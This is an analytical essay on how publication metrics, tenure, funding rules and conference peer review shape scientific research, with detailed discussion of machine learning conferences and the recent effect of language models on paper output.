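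The trend is harder to reconcile with the claim that metrics make research more incremental. The share of novel links hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, while evaluation by metrics was spreading. If growing pressure had made chemists more cautious, the share should have fallen. Foster and colleagues still see growing caution, because the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 to 188 and the share of novel links didn't rise with it. But ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many possible pairs, whether or not more of them are worth studying. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* gives the example of a young researcher who favours incremental experiments under pressure to publish. This interpretation is plausible, but the study pooled all authors and didn't compare young with old.

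There is better evidence that metrics undervalue novel work after it is published. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined more than a million articles published in 2001. They called an article novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to combinations from distant fields. For example, an article that cited both a fluid mechanics journal and a journal about ants might qualify. Only 11% of articles contained a new combination, and they classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

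A highly novel article had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in its field after 14 years than a comparable article with no new combinations. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary articles reach that level, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel ones do. But highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first three years, and more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower.

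These delays could matter a lot to an assistant professor who comes up for tenure after six years. A highly novel paper published in the third year will have had three years to collect citations, which is too short for its advantage to appear. The extra citations also tend to come from other fields, so they may do little to impress specialists on the committee. Novel papers can also take longer to publish. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), a summary of research on some 700,000 publications, reports that editors took longer over novel manuscripts, especially at journals with high impact factors.

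Wang and colleagues conclude that using short-term citations and impact factors is likely to discourage novel research. They measured the bias in these metrics, but not whether it changed scientists' plans. Their measure of novelty, an unusual mix of cited journals, is also only a rough sign of an original idea.

Replacing metrics with expert opinion wouldn't necessarily help novel work. In a 2016 experiment cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, and highly novel proposals got lower scores. Some scientists also doubt that more novelty is always better. One told Inside Science that "step-wise progress may sometimes be more important than disruptive innovation", though he agreed that panels of established scientists seldom fund truly innovative proposals.

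### Funding that tolerates failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the most direct test of whether different rewards produce bolder research. It compared the careers of American medical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with those of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. NIH grantees faced short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little chance of renewal after a failure.

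The institute picks people who are already doing very well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore chose NIH-funded scientists with similar achievements, gave more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group changed over time. If Hughes investigators had gone from two high-impact papers a year to four, while the comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one extra high-impact paper a year.

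Hughes investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of inquiry. These results support the view that short deadlines and harsh treatment of failure make scientists more cautious. They are stronger evidence than a national trend because similar scientists worked under each system in the same years.

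The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of metrics, however. A Hughes appointment brings money and prestige as well as time, and the institute may recognise promise that doesn't show in a publication record. The programmes also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the longer horizon from that of the greater freedom. The institute still judged results, but it did so later and forgave early failures. A funder with a few hundred investigators may also be able to see who is working hard, and by Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning it would then have less need to punish failure. A large public agency would find that difficult to copy.

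### Before and after tenure

Tenure offers another test, because it removes much of the career pressure on a researcher at a known time. In economics, the target before tenure is unusually narrow. Young economists want to publish in five journals: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, examined the careers of tenure-track economists hired by the top 35 American departments and found that papers in these journals strongly influenced who got tenure. The influence remained outsized after they controlled for the quality of the publications, according to the American Economic Association's *The tyranny of the top five* (2020).

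Many influential economics papers appear outside the top five journals, so departments that rely on those five overlook good work. Heckman and Moktan also argue that the practice encourages "careerism over creativity", but this is an inference, because their tenure data don't measure creativity. Targeting these journals creates different incentives from targeting a paper count. An economist gains little from splitting a study into three papers if none is substantial enough for a top journal, but may avoid subjects that the five journals' editors don't like.

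If career pressure holds back ambitious research, economists should attempt more of it once they have tenure. Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep tested this in 2018 with academics who had worked in the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. They reasoned that economists who took more risks should produce more failures and more "home runs", their term for papers with exceptionally many citations. Both the number of papers and the proportion of home runs peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade, while the number of poorly cited papers rose. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that tenured economists were making less effort and not taking more risks.

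Other disciplines don't follow quite the same pattern. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. Average output rose each year until just before tenure, then stayed near that level. Output fell after tenure in economics, business, mathematics, sociology and political science, but held up in the laboratory sciences, where professors run teams of students and junior researchers. Very few people stopped publishing, and far more doubled their output.

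The rise and sudden levelling off in publishing coincided with the date of tenure, whether people received it six or fourteen years after their doctorate. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe or to government laboratories showed no such break. Tripodi and colleagues caution that people on the tenure track are a selected group, but the pattern is good evidence that the tenure deadline affects how much academics publish.

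The results on novelty partly support the critics of career pressure. After tenure, papers with unusual combinations of references became more common, and about two-thirds of academics took up at least one new topic. But novelty rose gradually, without the sharp break seen in the number of papers. The gradual rise could reflect experience more than job security, although new projects also take years to produce papers. Academics may also take up new topics in any five-year period of their careers.

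Tripodi and colleagues also counted hits, which they defined as papers among the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year. Hits became rarer after tenure, both in number and as a share of papers, and academics tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. Papers from the years before tenure, when pressure was greatest, were slightly more conventional but more often influential, which goes against the simple view that researchers do more important work once they are secure.

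Hits could decline after tenure because researchers take more risks or put in less effort, but they could also decline if nothing about the research changed. Suppose every assistant professor has an even chance of producing a hit in any five-year period, and universities give tenure only to those who have had one. Everyone with tenure would then have had a hit in the five years before it, but only about half would have another in the five years after. This could affect the results of both tenure studies, because departments choose people partly for their past success. The rise in novelty could have a similar explanation if departments prefer conventional records.

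Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers take about four years to overtake ordinary ones in citations, and this delay may also exaggerate the decline. Some of the papers written after tenure came out as late as 2020, only four years before Tripodi and colleagues first released their study. A study that waited another ten years before counting citations might find a smaller decline.

Neither study followed people who failed to get tenure. Some of them may have taken the biggest risks, and a comparison of scientists who got tenure can't show what research was lost when others didn't. A better test would compare similar assistant professors whose universities gave them different amounts of time before the tenure decision, or had different rules about what counted toward it.

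### Large fields and "disruptive" papers

Some of the best-known claims that science has become more incremental come from studies of whole fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to already highly cited papers. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to ever join it.

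Chu and Evans suggest that people have too much to read. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, a scientist can look through many of them and notice an unusual one. With 100,000 a year, reviewers and readers rely on well-known work, and authors have to relate their ideas to it for those ideas to be considered. New ideas also arrive too fast for any of them to hold people's attention for long.

Chu and Evans's explanation implies that a field would stagnate if it grew large enough, even if no university counted papers. Career rewards could contribute indirectly if they increase the number of papers, but fields also grow because more people become scientists and more countries fund research. Fanelli and Larivière found that output per researcher, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen, which suggests that the growth in papers comes more from the growing number of scientists than from each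 scientist writing more. Chu and Evans also didn't compare fields of the same size under different career rules.

In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the "disruptiveness" of papers fell between 1945 and 2010, by 92% in the social sciences and 100% in the physical sciences. Their measure, the CD index, is based on whether later papers cite a paper together with its references or instead of them. If six later papers cite only the study, two cite both the study and its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that every later paper cites only the study, and −1 means that every later paper cites both.

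A paper with no recorded references gets a disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it, because the database can't show later papers also citing its references. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such papers produced the decline in average scores. Suppose 10% of the papers from 1945 lack a reference list in the database, compared with 1% of those from 2010, and all other papers score 0 on average. The average then falls from 0.10 to 0.01, a drop of 90%, even though science hasn't changed. The 2024 paper found that papers and patents with a score of exactly 1, most of them without references, drove the decline in six data sources.

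*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a reply to the critique, used the critics' data and measure, left out everything without references, and still found a significant decline. It points out that the critics' sample included children's books such as the *Captain Underpants* series, and counts nearly 100 studies that have documented falling disruptiveness, some without using citations. The reply makes it harder to dismiss the whole trend as a data error, but it doesn't show that the original figures of 92% and 100% are reliable estimates of its size.

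Longer reference lists can also lower the index, because the more works a study cites, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them too. Authors might add references to please reviewers or raise their own citation counts, but also because search engines make earlier work easier to find.

Even if the decline in disruptiveness were undisputed, it would not show that career metrics caused it. Park and colleagues found that disruptiveness fell fastest in the early decades, before most universities evaluated people by citation counts and long before the h-index. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. If a field publishes 100 highly disruptive papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 to 10,000, their share falls from 10% to 1%, even if nobody gave up a bold project for a safe one.

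## Machine learning's conference papers, 2014 to 2026

Few fields have grown as fast as machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Paper Copilot* (2025), and 18,790 in 2026, according to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors in 2026. These two conferences and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are the field's most prestigious venues. In machine learning, the conference paper is usually the final publication and the one employers count, whereas in most sciences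 a conference talk previews a journal article.

### A deadline every few months

Each conference has one main deadline a year. For NeurIPS 2021, authors submitted papers by 28 May and received decisions on 28 September, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Conferences limit a paper's main text to about eight to ten pages. Three or four reviewers score it, the authors reply, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, recommends a decision. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021 and 24.52% of 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

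Authors may submit a paper to only one conference at a time, but they can send a rejected paper to the next one. They seldom have to wait long, because the deadlines for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR usually fall around January, May and September, and more specialised conferences have deadlines in between. In 2014 the deadline for AAAI, a broader artificial intelligence conference, came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

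Applicants for doctoral places and research jobs list their accepted papers, and the conference name lets a busy reader see that a paper has passed a selective review. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, warn that the number of papers at top conferences is becoming a proxy for researcher quality, and that companies have begun to use it in performance reviews. In the neighbouring field of software engineering, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, report that it is said to "take 10 good papers" for a new PhD to get a good academic interview, and that industrial employers expect much the same. The Computing Research Association had called for evaluators to look at only three to five papers per person, but Shaw and colleagues say this hasn't worked, because rankings, funders and employers still reward higher counts.

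Ten papers in a five-year doctorate means two a year, which leaves little room for a project that takes three years. If a result is ready a week after one conference deadline, its authors must wait months for the next, and another group may publish something similar first. Longer projects run this risk for longer. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that the life cycle of AI research is often under seven months, that work is commonly out of date by the time its authors present it, and that a rejected paper may no longer be novel enough for the next conference.

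The page limit gives researchers a reason to divide a large study, since reviewers may not read the appendix. Reviewing conditions also favour papers that beat a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. A reviewer with several papers to judge in a few weeks can see at once that a new method scores 84 where the previous best scored 82, but checking an explanation of why the method works takes much longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which people neglect work that is hard to measure, though here the reviewers do the measuring.

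### The minimum publishable unit

*In Defense of the Paper* (Lockwood, 2021) argues that this system leads to salami slicing. Lockwood counts about five major conferences a year where researchers are expected to publish: NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and two in their own specialism. Funding and promotion reward the number of papers at these venues, because papers are easy to count and there is no objective measure of quality. A researcher who could publish either one good paper at NeurIPS or two weaker ones, at NeurIPS and AAAI, would therefore always choose two. Lockwood calls the result the minimum publishable unit, another name for the least publishable unit, and blames the incentives rather than the researchers.

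He makes a similar argument about benchmarks. Because a record score on a standard test helps a paper get accepted, the score becomes the goal, which he describes as a publication version of Goodhart's law. Researchers adjust a program's settings more or less at random until the score rises, then attribute the gain to a new idea. If a method's score varies by chance by about one point between training runs, a student who tries 20 variations, none of them a real improvement, can expect the best to score almost two points above the average. This will look like an advance if the paper reports only that run.

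Lockwood can support his claim about benchmarks with experiments in which random variation or small details of the code produced differences that authors had credited to algorithms. He has no such evidence for slicing. He says only that researchers can "subjectively" see papers becoming thinner, and he doesn't compare the field with one that has different deadlines or hiring rules. His assumption that two weaker papers would both be accepted also needs checking, because a selective conference might reject them, depending on how reliably its reviewers tell strong papers from weak ones.

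### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested whether independent committees reach the same verdicts on the same papers. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence had two committees review about a tenth of the submissions, without either knowing the other's verdict. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the programme in 2021, repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
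| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The disagreement rate looks modest because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected half. Random decisions in 2021 would have raised that share to 77%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed even less about which papers deserved special presentation. In 2021, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

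Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the conflicting committees to look at each other's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline, and in only 7% did they say the other committee had been right. The experiment may also have exaggerated the disagreement a little, because some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising.

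Reviewers' tastes seem to account for much of the rest. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Reviewers that year also judged whether a paper might have a major impact or was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". The two committees agreed less on this question than on overall scores, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.55 respectively. A student who tries to please reviewers with bold work therefore can't be sure what they will consider bold.

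Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

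NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the results hardly changed, even though many researchers believe that growth has made reviewing more erratic. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that a second committee would have disagreed 20% to 25% of the time, with no reliable trend. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

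### What a noisy review rewards

If conferences accepted one in four papers at random, a researcher who split one study into three papers would raise the expected number of acceptances from 0.25 to 0.75. The chance of getting at least one paper accepted would rise from 25% to 58%.

Actual reviewing is partly random and partly accurate, so splitting a study can still lead to more accepted papers. Suppose a researcher can write one full paper or two thin ones. If reviewers judged perfectly and set their standard between the two, they would accept the full paper and reject both thin ones. If noise changes the chances of acceptance to 50% for the full paper and 30% for each thin one, the full paper yields 0.5 acceptances on average and the two thin ones yield 0.6. More generally, splitting a study in two raises the expected count whenever a thin paper has more than half the full paper's chance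 of acceptance. Lockwood assumed that both thin papers get in, but his argument requires only this weaker condition. Nobody has measured the chances of full and thin papers from the same study, so the experiments make his argument plausible but don't confirm it.

The 2021 results can be used to estimate how much resubmission raises a paper's chance of acceptance. A paper chosen at random had a 22.7% chance of acceptance by one committee. If that committee rejected it, it had a 14.9% chance with the other, for a total of 34.2%. In a pure lottery, the total would be 40.2%. A second attempt therefore raises a paper's chances by about half, even if the paper hasn't improved. These figures assume that the next conference has similar standards, and they don't cover a third attempt.

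Many authors resubmit rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them in other venues, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that conferences receive so many submissions partly because authors face no immediate penalty for sending in unready work or recycling rejected papers. The burden falls on reviewers instead. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models authors who keep resubmitting until a conference accepts their paper. In the model, papers below the conference's official threshold eventually get in, so the real threshold is lower. A conference can respond by raising the official threshold, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary.

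Noise in reviewing matters most to people with few papers. Suppose many equally good students each submit eight papers, and each paper has an independent 25% chance of acceptance. The average student gets two accepted, but one in ten gets none and about one in nine gets four or more. An employer who ranks these students by accepted papers is ranking them by luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A real ranking would be better, since students differ in ability and reviewers can partly detect it. But Cortes and Lawrence warn against relying on counts from top conferences because of this noise, especially for people early in their careers.

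A paper's topic can also affect its chances of acceptance. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with similar scores had different acceptance rates depending on their topic. In the most extreme comparison, one topic's rate was eight times another's, though typical differences were much smaller. Researchers who noticed this pattern could choose topics with higher acceptance rates, but the study didn't examine whether any do.

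### More authors, or more papers from each?

If conferences reward quantity, one might expect each researcher to be producing more. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, tested this with records from 2010 to 2025, mainly of computer science preprints on arXiv. They started from an identity that holds by definition under fractional counting:

papers = number of authors × average output per author

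Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the increase in papers from 2022 to 2025. When they credited each paper only to its first author, the figure was 91.1%, which allows for a modest rise in output per person. They compared the logarithms of author growth and growth in output per author, since the two factors multiply. For example, if a field's papers double while its authors increase by 90%, output per author rises by about 5% (2 / 1.9 = 1.05), and author growth accounts for 93% of the increase in papers.

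Over the longer period, fractional output fell, even though people put their names on more papers.

| Yearly average | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on which an author appears | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Fractional output per author | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

The last row is the first divided by the second. Formal publications and ICLR submissions show the same pattern. Between 2017 and 2025, ICLR submissions grew 23.9-fold and the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019) similarly found, in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, that the number of authors at top computer science conferences had grown 50% faster than the number of papers. Fanelli and Larivière's finding that shared credit explains longer publication lists therefore seems to hold in a field and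 period their study didn't cover.

But a stable average can hide changes among the people it covers. Li and colleagues divided researchers who published in 2021 and in 2025 into groups and calculated each group's average fractional output. The bottom row is derived from their figures.

| Authors | Number | Output in 2021 | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
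| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | none |
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | none | 0.328 |
| Returned after an absence | 36,574 | none | 0.493 |
| Everyone active that year | 155,620, then 308,583 | 0.498 | 0.493 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41.3%. Average output per author still fell slightly, because two-thirds of the authors in 2025 were newcomers, who each produced about a third as much. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found a similar split, in which AI preprints per author showed no evident growth overall but rose clearly among people who had been posting since before 2000.

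The 41.3% rise can't be attributed to growing pressure or productivity alone, because the same people were four years further into their careers. A doctoral student in 2021 might have been running a laboratory by 2025. A comparable figure for 2017 to 2021 would help show how much of the rise is ordinary career progress. The group also leaves out everyone who had no paper in 2025. Across all 155,620 authors from 2021, average output falls from 0.498 to 0.432 if those absent in 2025 are counted as zero. That comparison has the opposite bias, since it starts with people who happened to publish in 2021. Some of the increase could also come from researchers posting more of their papers on arXiv, where computer science grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023 while formal publications only doubled. AI writing tools, which spread during those four years, could also have contributed.

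The gains were also uneven. Li and colleagues looked at the 5% of researchers with the most first-author papers from 2018 to 2020. Among those who published in both 2021 and 2025, the average number of first-author papers rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two a year, so the increase was concentrated in a minority. In a similar group selected by fractional output, 56% produced more and 43% produced less.

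The average machine learning author's name appears on more papers than before, but their share of the work hasn't grown. Among established researchers who kept publishing, average output rose a good deal, though many produced less than before. Li and colleagues advise employers not to raise their expectations for everyone to match the rising average.

Chen and colleagues report that output per person in AI doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. This result and Li and colleagues' seem to contradict each other, but they can both be right because they count people differently. Chen and colleagues divided the number of papers by the number of professors, while Li and colleagues divided it by everyone who signed a paper. If a professor's group grows from three students to six and each student still writes one paper a year, output per professor doubles without anyone working faster,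 and output per author stays the same.

The identity also can't explain why there are more authors. Suppose 100 papers have 200 authors between them, and each team then adds one person who would otherwise have published nothing. There are now 300 authors, and average output has fallen from half a paper to a third of a paper, though there are still only 100 papers. Such additions increase the number of authors in Li and colleagues' data, whether the new authors did real work or were added as a favour. In 2025, 90.3% of the authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper had signed just one paper, with at least four co-authors. The first-author figure of 91.1% avoids this problem, and it also suggests that growth in the number of people is the main cause.

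### Authors with dozens of papers

Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, analysed 87,137 papers from 11 conferences and found a growing number of researchers with dozens of papers at the same conference in one year. Output is concentrated even when credit for each paper is divided among co-authors. According to Li and colleagues' figures, some 2,500 people, fewer than 1% of authors, each had more than four papers' worth of this fractional credit in 2025, and together they accounted for about 11% of the total.

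Author order suggests how the longest lists come about. Zhong gives the figures for ICLR 2025:

| Submissions by | Most prolific person | 100th most prolific |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 7 | 3 |
| Last author | 34 | 8 |
| Author in any position | 42 | 14 |

As in most disciplines, the first author usually leads the work, and the last is often the head of the group. Nobody was first author on more than seven submissions, so the person with 42 can't have led most of them. Supervisors with large laboratories and people who advise many projects would produce this pattern, but it would look the same if some of them had contributed almost nothing.

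Zhong thinks a limit on submissions per person would mostly remove secondary names from papers without reducing the number of papers, though he admits he has no direct evidence. If he is right, prolific authors are a problem for anyone who compares researchers by whole counts, but they are not the main source of reviewers' workload.

Submitting many papers also makes a researcher less dependent on luck in peer review. ICLR accepted about 31% of submissions between 2017 and 2025, by Huang's counts. At that rate, a person with 42 submissions could expect about 13 acceptances, and a few unlucky reviews would hardly matter, while a student with one submission could easily end up with nothing. This gives students a reason to join several projects.

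The dispute about hyper-prolific authors goes well beyond computer science. In *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, Grove (2026) reports that Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, excluded 432 people from its list of highly cited researchers in November 2025 because of concerns about extreme publication rates. Defenders of these authors reply that large teams have changed what authorship means.

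### Did bigger conferences publish less influential papers?

If conferences had grown by accepting thin papers, citations should have grown more slowly than the number of papers. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, examined 60,406 papers from seven conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR but not ICML, between 2014 and 2024. For each year, they divided the growth in citations by the growth in papers. If a conference publishes 50% more papers and they collect 80% more citations, the ratio is 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2. A ratio below 1 means that citations per paper have fallen.

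They report that this ratio declined at all seven conferences and conclude that impact hasn't grown in proportion to size. But a ratio that falls while staying above 1 doesn't mean that impact is falling. The yearly ratio was between 1.00 and 1.99 at NeurIPS and between 0.92 and 1.38 at ICLR, so citations at both roughly kept pace with growth or exceeded it. AAAI's ratio fell below 1 after 2022. At IJCAI, another broad AI conference, nearly half of the papers from 2024 had no citations within the one-year window.

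The study has a serious flaw. Its formula divides one positive number by another, which can't give a negative ratio, yet it reports negative ratios for some conferences, such as −5.0 for IJCAI in 2016. The results for NeurIPS and ICLR don't have this obvious problem, but they also deserve some caution because citations tend to rise in a growing field, whether or not the average paper is any better. The figures count against the simple claim that the leading conferences expanded by accepting work that nobody uses. They can't rule out that more of the work is incremental, because other researchers often cite a small improvement on a popular method.

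*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that words emphasising a paper's novelty, importance and similar qualities rose from 1.10 per 100 words in NeurIPS abstracts in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, a faster rise than in arXiv papers outside machine learning. Competition for reviewers' attention is one plausible reason. However, the gap between NeurIPS and the other papers widened after 2022, when AI writing assistants became common, so these tools may explain part of the rise.

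### What the conferences do well

Conferences give authors a decision on a known date. NeurIPS took four months in 2021, which would be quick for many journals, and authors can post a preprint in the meantime so that other researchers can read the work sooner. Results in machine learning age within months, so a slower and more careful review would sometimes end after readers had moved on. Deadlines also make people finish and write up work that they might otherwise keep adjusting.

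The system is unusually open. Zhong points out that authors pay no publication fees and readers face no paywalls. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many papers it rejects, which let Huang study them. NeurIPS used scarce reviewing time to measure how inconsistent its own reviewing was, and published the embarrassing result. Attending is expensive, and travel and visas exclude some people, but ICML stopped requiring authors to attend in person in 2026.

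Anonymous review helps newcomers. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance paper showed how much a famous name can sway reviewers. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, although a preprint can reveal them. Benchmarks also help outsiders, because an unknown student who beats the best published score has evidence that doesn't depend on a professor's recommendation. Lockwood criticizes the incentives but defends the paper as a format for a similar reason. He argues that anyone who has done the research can write it up without also having to build an interactive website or make a polished video.

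Many newcomers enter the field, but fewer of them are beginners than the totals suggest. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Among those who were new to computer science and started between 2010 and 2022, 70.7% of those whose first paper had an experienced co-author published in the field again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those in all-newcomer teams. Experienced researchers may choose the most promising beginners, so this doesn't prove that their help made the difference. But it is a reason not to treat every extra co-author as padding, since some of them trained the first author.

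## What changed when AI could write papers, 2022 to 2026

Until recently, even a thin paper took weeks and required some knowledge of the field, because somebody had to run the analysis, find the earlier literature and write several thousand words that a specialist would accept. A committee that counted papers was therefore partly measuring effort and basic competence. Researchers can now leave much of that work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

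Suppose a strong researcher needs two months to produce a publishable paper and a weak one needs six. After a year the strong researcher has six papers and the weak one has two, so a committee can rank them correctly without reading the papers. A tool that halved both times would double both counts and leave the ranking unchanged. But if AI takes over the work at which the strong researcher was faster, and each researcher needs only a week per paper to supervise it, both can produce about 50 papers a year. The count then mainly reflects how many papers each chose to submit.

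*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review in which researchers know how good their own work is, but editors see only how ambitious it looks. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish something valuable. While ambitious-looking work is hard to produce, weak researchers have little reason to imitate it. Once it becomes easy enough, they do, so editors spend more of the reviewers' time on weak papers and reviewers offer less of it. Beyond that point, the amount of knowledge that peer review verifies stops growing and may shrink, even if editors respond in the best possible way. Making such work easier to produce would not do this harm if editors could observe quality directly.

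A paper that takes little work to produce can still be good. AI systems now also produce major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For example, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified and praised the result. Once someone has checked a proof, it doesn't matter how long it took to find. But counting papers gives such a result the same credit as a routine paper that took an afternoon.

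Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million articles in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30% in 2025. Part of the growth comes from an increase in the number of authors, which explains most of the recent rise in computer science. The shortage of reviewers began before ChatGPT. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

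### Output after adopting a language model

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much more individual researchers produce with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the month of their first abstract flagged for AI use, then compared the change in their output after that month with the change for similar researchers who had no flagged abstracts. They excluded the core AI subfields, where the number of papers was growing rapidly anyway.

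Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, by 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The gains ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference would make sense if the models mostly made it easier to write in a second language.

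Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that dating adoption from a researcher's first flagged paper creates an apparent gain even if AI has no effect. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin every month and posts two papers for heads and none for tails, an average of one a month. A useless detector flags half of all papers at random. In eight typical months, four have two papers, and only one of those four escapes a flag. The five months without a flag therefore contain two papers, or 0.4 a month. All the months before the first flag are unflagged, so they average 0.4 papers, while the months after it average one. Output seems to rise after adoption even though the researcher's underlying rate of posting hasn't changed.

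Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. When they dated each author's AI adoption to the first paper flagged by the detector, they found a statistically significant gain in output 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random. They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data, replacing the detector with rules that couldn't detect AI. The percentages below are converted from their estimates.

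| What set the adoption date | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| AI detector, applied to years before ChatGPT | 12% |

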